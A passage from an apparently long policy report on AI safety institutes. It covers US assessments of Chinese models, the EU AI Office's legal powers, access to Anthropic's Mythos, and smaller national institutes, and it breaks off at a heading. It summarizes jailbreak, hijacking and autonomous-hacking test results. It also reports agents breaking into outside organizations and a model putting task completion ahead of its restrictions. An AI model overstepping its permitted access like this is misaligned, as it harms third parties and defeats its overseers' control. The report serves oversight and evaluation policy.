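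In May 2026, the center reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro and reached the opposite of its earlier finding on price. CAISI (2026) judged the model about eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

Two reports followed in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI wrote the other report, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, jointly with the UK institute. On September 17, CAISI called a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

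The center's findings became more favorable to Chinese models over the year, which is some evidence that the center is honest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials who want tighter export controls or more money for American AI also benefit from a report that China is close behind.

### Eight months or two

The center's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro relies on item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The center fits the abilities and difficulties to a large table of results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

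V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving a task, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The center then compared V4 with earlier American models and found that it matched GPT-5, which was released about eight months before V4.

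In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek and the center had chosen different tests. On five of the center's nine benchmarks, all in science and mathematics, V4 beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on three others: ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles; PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language; and a set of hacking challenges. The first two are not public, and the center estimated V4's score on the third from only some of the tasks.

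The center committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. Private questions also guard against models that were trained on the public ones. If V4 had been trained on the public questions, it would do well on public tests and badly on private ones, much as it did. But the results would look similar if the private tests happened to suit American models, and readers cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the questions. ARC-AGI-2 is the easier of the two private tests to trust, because a private foundation wrote it and keeps the questions.

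The choice of tests also affects comparisons over time. The GLM-5.2 report omitted ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done very poorly, so the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may be partly due to the change in tests.

### Were the conditions equal?

The GLM-5.2 report is the best source on this question because it gives the settings for each side. Companies can train a model to refuse requests, and they can also add filters that screen requests and answers. The center treated these filters differently in different tests.

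| | American closed models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | Cloud services | The center's own cloud servers, from downloaded weights |
| Filters in tests of ability | Off | None |
| Filters in tests of safeguards | On, as for the public | None, as when users run it themselves |
| Training to refuse | Left in place | Left in place |

The center made conditions in its tests of ability about as equal as it could. Models used the same basic agent software and had the same budgets on each benchmark. Staff reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. They also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

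On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored 38.1% and 57.2%. On graduate-level science questions, the three models scored within two points of one another. Expressing the American lead as a single number of months therefore hides how much it varies by subject.

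The safeguard tests compared American products with their filters on to a Chinese model that had none. People use the models this way, so the comparison is fair as advice to someone choosing between them, but it is poor evidence that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. The center did not test Z.ai's own online service, and it warned that results there might differ, particularly on safeguards.

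Some of the results favored GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when the testers simply asked it, as an agent, to build attacks on ten software flaws. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether it was right, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would have looked dangerous.

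Outsiders can check the Chinese scores on public benchmarks much more easily than the American ones. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat those benchmarks, but repeating them on the American models requires the companies' help, because the public cannot use those models with the filters off. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench, the hijacking test or the safeguard tests, because the center keeps the questions private.

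### A hit piece?

The harshest critic of the 2025 report was Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models and called the report a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objected that the center had used secret benchmarks, had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, had not tested American models for American bias, and had not clearly distinguished DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, from its weights, which people can run on their own computers. Hartford also pointed out that the report contained no evidence of a backdoor in the weights.

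The second objection is wrong because gpt-oss is an open-weight model. But the comparison with gpt-oss does not help Lutnick's case. In CAISI's December figures, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two for hacking. American AI dominated if readers compared DeepSeek with the best closed models, but much less clearly if they compared it with a downloadable American one. Hartford is right about backdoors, but a model without one can still harm its user by following an attacker's planted instructions.

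The objection about bias is the most serious, because it concerns the one measure that is openly political. The center counted how often models' answers matched Chinese Communist Party positions. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote its own test because no standard one existed. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that the 2025 version had 190 questions. The headline result was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did.

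The rates behind that result were low. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking used a version of the test that had more questions and was more useful to a buyer. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

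Users have good reason to want this information. But an agency of a rival government chose the questions and decided which answers were misleading, and it had no equivalent test for the US government's positions. A foreign ministry could reasonably accept the hacking scores and ignore these results.

The political results had disappeared from the center's reports by May 2026, when its assessment of V4 Pro included none. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have none either. The White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing its model reviews a month after the V4 Pro assessment, so that order cannot be the original reason for the omission. American lawmakers want these results more than foreign governments do. In an August letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Ro Khanna complained about the omission and asked Lutnick whether the center would test future Chinese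 models for propaganda.

### Britain's name on the Kimi K3 report

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark in its own report, so the settings had probably changed. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

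The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attack. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it initial access.

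Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes published their results on July 23, so they probably tested a version hosted on someone else's servers. They cited K3's hosting setup as the reason for running only a few tests. A company that hosts a model can see what testers ask and can cut them off. Once testers have downloaded the weights, the company can do neither, which is why the center could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's consent.

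The UK institute's signature made the K3 report harder to dismiss as American trade policy. Its government has less at stake in the contest between American and Chinese developers, and the institute still publishes unflattering results about American models. But it is not neutral, because it needs American companies' permission to test their unreleased models and Britain is a close American ally. A reader in Beijing may therefore find the joint report little more credible than a purely American one. The report also counts as only one measurement, because both institutes signed the same set of results.

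For that reason, the UK institute's work on GLM-5.2 may be better evidence. In July, UK AISI published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, the model the Americans had also named, on short tasks, but closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer attacks. It therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two institutes share software and may share some mistakes, but they reached the same answer in separate reports.

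### Other people's measurements

Private testers have also used the open weights. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reports that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and found strong technical skill in areas such as reverse engineering. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. That gap is close to the official estimates for GLM-5.3's predecessor, and Epoch is independent of the Commerce Department.

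Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3 need more caution because Anthropic sells a competing product. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The GLM-5.3 result agrees with the center's findings on GLM-5.2, and anyone can check it by downloading the model.

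A November 2026 test by the Israeli company A Security was more favorable to Chinese models. The company asked seven models to find flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them, GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and the other American models did worse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each test environment had 14 flaws, so the gap between 93% and 86% is about one flaw. The company tested no Anthropic model, and every model worked inside the company's own system of agents. The test does not refute the official ranking, but a firm that wants to check its website may learn more from it than from tests of attacks on the Chrome browser.

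The same buyer also cares about cost. DeepSeek's model cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest American model. Those figures exclude the cost of part of a full scan, but they help explain why warnings from Washington have not stopped companies from using Chinese models. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

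The committee also warned that the models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible, so a good test result will never fully clear a Chinese model with American officials. Those who distrust its developer can treat any good result as incomplete while still accepting every bad one.

### China outside the network

China attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 but did not join the governments that agreed there to work together on testing, and it has never belonged to the network. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as China's counterpart to the national institutes. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, whereas the British and American institutes are single government offices with their own testing staff.

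The Chinese state has begun to build its own tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July on a state-led benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. Chinese companies also test Chinese models. Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was much safer than earlier ones but sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. The criticism is notable because it appeared in a Party newspaper, though Fangcun's chief executive was quick to describe the faults as common to the whole industry.

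China is promoting a separate organization abroad. On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that observers see it as a rival to American-led efforts. Xi also warned against stretching national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. That objection would apply to the center's reports on "adversary AI".

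Another Chinese reaction also criticized motives rather than the measurements. In September the Chinese site Huxiu published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The Chinese introduction called the report a product of confrontational thinking and the supposed threats a way to lobby for the suppression of China. The proposal also has a practical fault, since the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. It published on Kimi K3 after seven days, but had to call the results preliminary and estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

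The case for admitting China to the network is that a Chinese institute could improve the testing of Chinese models. Chinese developers make some of the strongest open-weight models, and nobody can recall those models after release. A Chinese institute might persuade Moonshot or Z.ai to share a model before release, while faults can still be fixed, and no current member is likely to get that chance. Moonshot would also find it harder to dismiss a finding that Chinese testers had confirmed, and an African government choosing between American and Chinese models could compare test results from both countries.

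However, members might stop speaking freely to one another. They already keep the most sensitive material out of the network, so the direct loss of secrets would be small, but the UK and the US would have a strong reason to withhold detailed methods they might otherwise share. The House committee's report has an annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's cyber force. An American administration that believes the two are connected would probably leave the network rather than discuss hacking tests with a Chinese delegation. A Chinese institute would also have trouble proving its independence from the Party, though the US center's silence on American models makes it harder for Washington to press that objection.

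The members could invite Chinese testers to a single exercise without settling the question of membership. The exercise would test two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, with public questions and an agreed method. Both sides would publish their scores and transcripts for both models. If the results differed, the teams could look for the cause in the transcripts, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024.

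## The EU AI Office and its legal powers

The European Union has a law that lets it demand access to some AI models and fine a company that refuses. The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, holds the EU's seat in the network, and its AI Office tests models and enforces the law. Testers in London and Washington can examine open-weight Chinese models, as anyone can, but they need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased American one.

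The AI Office's main job under the AI Act concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every company that puts such a model on the European market, called a "provider", must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

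### From a request to a recall

The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can ask for the documents that a provider was already required to draw up, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying.

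If a company's answers to the Office are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also test one of the most advanced models to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. Before either kind of test, it must consult a board of member states' representatives. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the possible fine.

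*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out how much access to AI models the European Commission can ask for. This includes access to the source code, the model's weights and the servers that run it, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". By contrast, Anthropic's agreement with METR, the most generous voluntary arrangement so far, excludes the models' architecture. The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of what the testers do, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer.

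The same regulation's independence rule requires the Commission to consider, before appointing an expert, any contract the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule may be awkward to apply because METR, Apollo Research and the other nonprofits that know frontier models best have agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. It does not automatically exclude them, but a provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

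Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk that a test has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider of one of the most advanced models can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement.

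Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all offenses it covers. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

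The AI Office can fine a developer for withholding a model, but Articles 92 and 93 do not empower it to enter the developer's premises and take what was withheld. A rich developer could in principle pay the fine and keep its model secret.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when all four powers took effect.

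Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI had come into force. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also gave the Office extra powers, including on-site inspections, as the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports, and fines that accumulate for each day a breach continues. Article 75c (2026) limits these fines to companies whose AI systems run on their own models or form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, describes both powers as applying to model providers. The Office may therefore also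 be able to use the fines against some frontier developers, such as OpenAI, which built ChatGPT on its own models.

### The first requests

The Office used the first of its powers, requesting information, within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler is closer to the events because Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU.

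The Commission sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The other set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, disclosed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The questions came after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

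Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to a Reuters story summarized in the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and then made formal requests.

There is no public sign yet that the Office has forced a company to submit to a test, ordered a measure or imposed a fine, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. Christoph points out that when the EU began enforcing its Digital Services Act against large platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

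### Signatories and a refusal

The act's duties are broad, and a code of practice translates them into specific steps. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows its three chapters has an accepted way to show that it complies with the act.

According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by mid-September 2025. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta refused to sign.

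Meta must comply with the act even though it refused to sign the code. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can expect more requests for information than the signatories, and more detailed ones. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code is voluntary in that a company can choose another way to comply, but the company has to convince the Office that its approach works.

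### Who received Mythos

Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in spring 2026, shows how legal power compares with a developer's trust. In April Anthropic gave a preview to about 40 organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers could exploit them. Members could use the model only for defense, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reports that the UK institute had tested the model before the rollout and was the only known government body outside the United States with access.

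| Public body | When it received Mythos | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| US national security and other departments | Spring 2026 | Testing and internal use, in cooperation with Anthropic |
| UK institute | Before the April rollout | Evaluation, but no access to the later Mythos 5.1 before its release |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offer in late May, access by September 10 | Testing of Mythos 5, but not of Mythos 5.1 |
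| EU AI Office | No reported access | None |

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that the Commission had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI was sharing its own hacking model with the AI Office. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP reported that Regnier then said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once the AI Office's powers began in August.

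Late in May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask Anthropic in person for access to its Mythos model. A person familiar with the plans said that any access would probably need the US government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Days later, Anthropic offered access to ENISA rather than the AI Office. According to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model.

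The US export order of June 12 then cut off foreign users. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on July 1 that the offer had not yet led to access. Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months by the time ENISA could test it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

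Trust clearly led to faster access in this case. The UK institute already had a memorandum with Anthropic and a record of finding faults the company wanted to fix, and it saw the model months before any EU body did. But for most of this time the AI Office had no legal power to use, so the episode is not a fair test of the law.

The access came five weeks after the powers took effect. Regnier attributed it to "constructive engagement", though the prospect of a formal demand and the White House's easing of its restrictions in the meantime may also have helped. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from both the UK institute and ENISA despite its relationships with them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

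### A model that is not on sale in Europe

Even if its powers had been in force in April, the Office might have struggled to demand access to Mythos. The act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission (2024) explains that this means making the model available in the Union for the first time. The act also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, according to a recital quoted by gdpr.blog.hu (2024). A model that stays on its developer's servers in California therefore seems to be outside the Office's reach.

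Project Glasswing was a less clear case. The Commission's definition of a provider covers models supplied free of charge, so not charging for a model does not exempt its developer from the act. In June Anthropic extended access to Mythos to 150 more companies in 15 countries, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. If any of them was in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model had reached the European market. Anthropic could answer that a restricted trial for a few vetted companies is still preparation for a launch.

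The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins raise a similar question. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents. Both happened during testing, which could support a research exemption. But a test in which an agent breaks into another company's computers has effects outside the laboratory, and both developers are already subject to the act because they sell other models in Europe. The Office would be in a stronger position asking how they control their released models than demanding an unreleased one.

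The EU AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The UK institute has no legal right to such notice. But notification does not give the Commission access to the model, and the EU's legal claim to access is weakest before launch, when testing is most useful.

A tougher demand could also backfire, because a developer that dislikes the terms can delay or skip a European launch if it earns enough in other markets. European companies would then have to wait for a tool that finds flaws in their software, or go without it, while attackers elsewhere could use similar models against them. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Mythos partly to understand the danger of such attacks, which existed whether or not the model was sold in Europe.

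### Forty safety staff and a panel of sixty

The Office employed more than 140 people in June 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit is somewhat larger than the whole US center but much smaller than the UK institute, and it has to supervise companies as well as test models.

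More staff are expected, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), published by the Associated Press at the end of July, describes a new enforcement team of 38. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people across the two units that enforce the rules, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. These groups probably overlap. The numbers are well below what some Europeans have asked for. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in those units, and the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

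The European Commission's *European AI Office* does not give a separate budget for the Office or name its testing contractors, so outsiders cannot easily compare its spending with London's or tell how much of its testing it contracts out. Under the July regulation, the Office can hire help by drawing up a list of approved experts, using ordinary public procurement, or appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly. The panel has 60 independent experts on two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the Office on testing as its lead scientific adviser.

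The AI Office is also building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German site Heise. It was still building them in September 2026, which suggests that its technical capacity lagged well behind its broad legal rights of access.

The EU AI Office's expert authority is modest so far. The best public evidence of its skill is its part in the network's July 2025 hacking exercise, and it has published nothing comparable to the UK institute's findings on closed models. It has the advantage in independence from developers, because it can insist on access without needing their goodwill. It will find openness harder, because its rules protect business secrets that it obtains in formal proceedings, and the public may never see much of its best evidence.

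### A regulator among testers

Some members of the network may see the AI Office's power to fine developers as a drawback. A developer that admits a fault to the UK institute can expect help fixing it, but the same admission to the AI Office could become evidence against the developer. This concern could explain why Anthropic chose ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. A simpler possible explanation is that Glasswing was a cybersecurity program and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

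OpenAI's behavior suggests the opposite, since it gave the Office its hacking model less than three months before the powers took effect, when it knew they were coming. Both companies also reported their agents' break-ins voluntarily. The formal questions that followed may have made the companies more careful, since their lawyers could conclude that they should have kept quiet or sent more.

Other institutes also have promises to keep. The July regulation lets a company accused of an infringement see much of the Commission's file, though not its correspondence with "other competent authorities". It also lets the Commission disclose and use whatever it needs to prove the infringement. If the UK institute gave the Commission a transcript of a failed safeguard, it could help to fine a company whose permission it needs for its next test. This problem did not arise in July 2025, when the Office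 could not yet fine anyone and the members tested models that anyone could download. With closed models, I expect British testers to share their methods with Brussels more readily than their results, but no published example shows whether they do.

The counterargument is that a network including the AI Office has at least one member whose right to test does not depend on an American president or a developer's goodwill. A White House instruction stopped most of the US center's reports on American models, but no such instruction can bind the AI Office. Its powers come from a statute that only the EU's own legislators can change. When they amended it in 2026 to give companies more time, they left the powers over general-purpose models alone.

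That right is still hard to use. The most capable models belong to American companies, and the US government can cut off their foreign users, as it did with Mythos in June. A company in that position cannot obey both governments and would probably obey its own. The EU also faces political pressure. Soares reports that when the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with consequences. The Commission had nevertheless gone ahead with the fine, which is some evidence that it would do the same under the AI Act.

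Researchers and civil society groups urged the AI Office that month to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Other governments would learn far more about the Office from its first compulsory test of a closed American model than from another round of letters.

Christoph hopes that the EU's enforcement will produce information that regulators elsewhere can build on. Whether it does depends on how much the Commission is willing and able to release. Countries such as Japan and Kenya cannot invoke the AI Act, so they benefit from the Office's powers only if it shares its findings or if a developer fixes a model for Europe and sells the same version everywhere else.

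## What the smaller institutes can do

The other seven members of the network have neither the EU's legal powers nor the early access that developers have given British and American testers. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea each have an institute of some kind, while Kenya joined without one. India has an institute but does not belong to the network.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares "middle powers", which it defines as jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer of their own. It includes the UK and the EU among them. Eleven of the 20 had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU AI Office could act on what it found.

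| Country | Founded | Host | Budget | Staff | Agreements with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | About 23 soon after launch | Anthropic, October 2025 |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a center opened in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | – | None known |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | – | Cohere, on research. In April 2026 it was still negotiating access to OpenAI's safety protocols. |
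| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year (planned) | At least 30 (planned) | None known |
| France | January 2025 | The prime minister's defense and security secretariat | – | – | None known |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | – | Anthropic, 2026, with the government |
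| Kenya | No institute | – | – | – | None known |
| India (not a member) | January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, through the IndiaAI Mission | Up to ₹200 million to start | – | None known |

Dashes mark missing figures. The numbers for Japan and South Korea date from 2024, so both institutes may have grown since. Cohere, a Toronto company, builds general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that it uses too little computing power to count as a frontier developer.

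The institutes in Singapore and Canada each have roughly US$7 million to US$8 million a year, and Australia's has about US$5 million. The US center's budget is not much larger, but most frontier developers are American and the US government can restrict what they sell.

### Methods and languages in Singapore

Singapore's institute has built its reputation on questions it can answer without a developer's permission, and it led part of every joint test the network has published. For example, Singapore has Malay speakers who can test whether open-weight models give dangerous advice in Malay, which a company in California has little commercial reason to check in its own model.

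Singapore's government also publishes its methods. Schwab and colleagues list several of its guides to testing, including a 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models. AI Verify is one of the few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks for testers to try. Carpenter would count this influence over other people's methods as a kind of power, and a small country can exercise it with few resources.

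The guides are voluntary, however. Most of the rules and guides that Schwab and colleagues studied, in Singapore and elsewhere, name a kind of test without specifying what result counts as a failure. A developer can follow such a guide, get a poor result and release the model anyway.

Singapore has brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). Neither of the network's two leading members could easily have hosted that meeting.

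India could specialize in a similar way. Its electronics ministry consulted Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in October 2024 and decided that the institute should set standards and identify risks instead of regulating. The institute assigns projects to universities and other partners. The government wants it to use Indian data and reflect the country's many languages. The network has already tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member. The network's AI judge was especially unreliable in Telugu, and an Indian institute could supply more human reviewers whether or not it joined the network.

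### Japan's agreement with Anthropic

A small institute can also deal directly with a developer. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025 and a memorandum with the Australian government in 2026. Such an agreement lets testers in Tokyo question the company themselves instead of waiting for the British or American institutes to share what they have learned. But the developer still decides which models to share, and since 2026 the White House has also influenced that decision.

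On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a Politico report summarized in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to show these models to the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

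The official was probably exaggerating, since the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and later received Mythos 5.2. But if Washington can put the UK institute at the back of the queue despite its long record of finding faults, Japan's memorandum offers little protection against the same treatment.

Japan may have more influence as a customer. A 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. It binds only these companies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies generally understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The purchasing ministries hold this power, though, and the institute can only advise them.

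South Korea has relied more on legislation. Its Framework Act of 2025 requires companies that develop or deploy AI to assess and manage risks. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they list Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty. Either way, the Korean institute has no power to enforce the act.

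The smaller institutes have also signed agreements with one another. Canada and Australia agreed in March 2026 to do joint research and exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026, and the department's announcement). The Canadian and Korean institutes signed a similar agreement in July (Canada NewsWire, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). Such agreements can save the partners work, but none of the three countries has a leading developer whose unreleased models it could offer the others.

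### What Canada got from OpenAI

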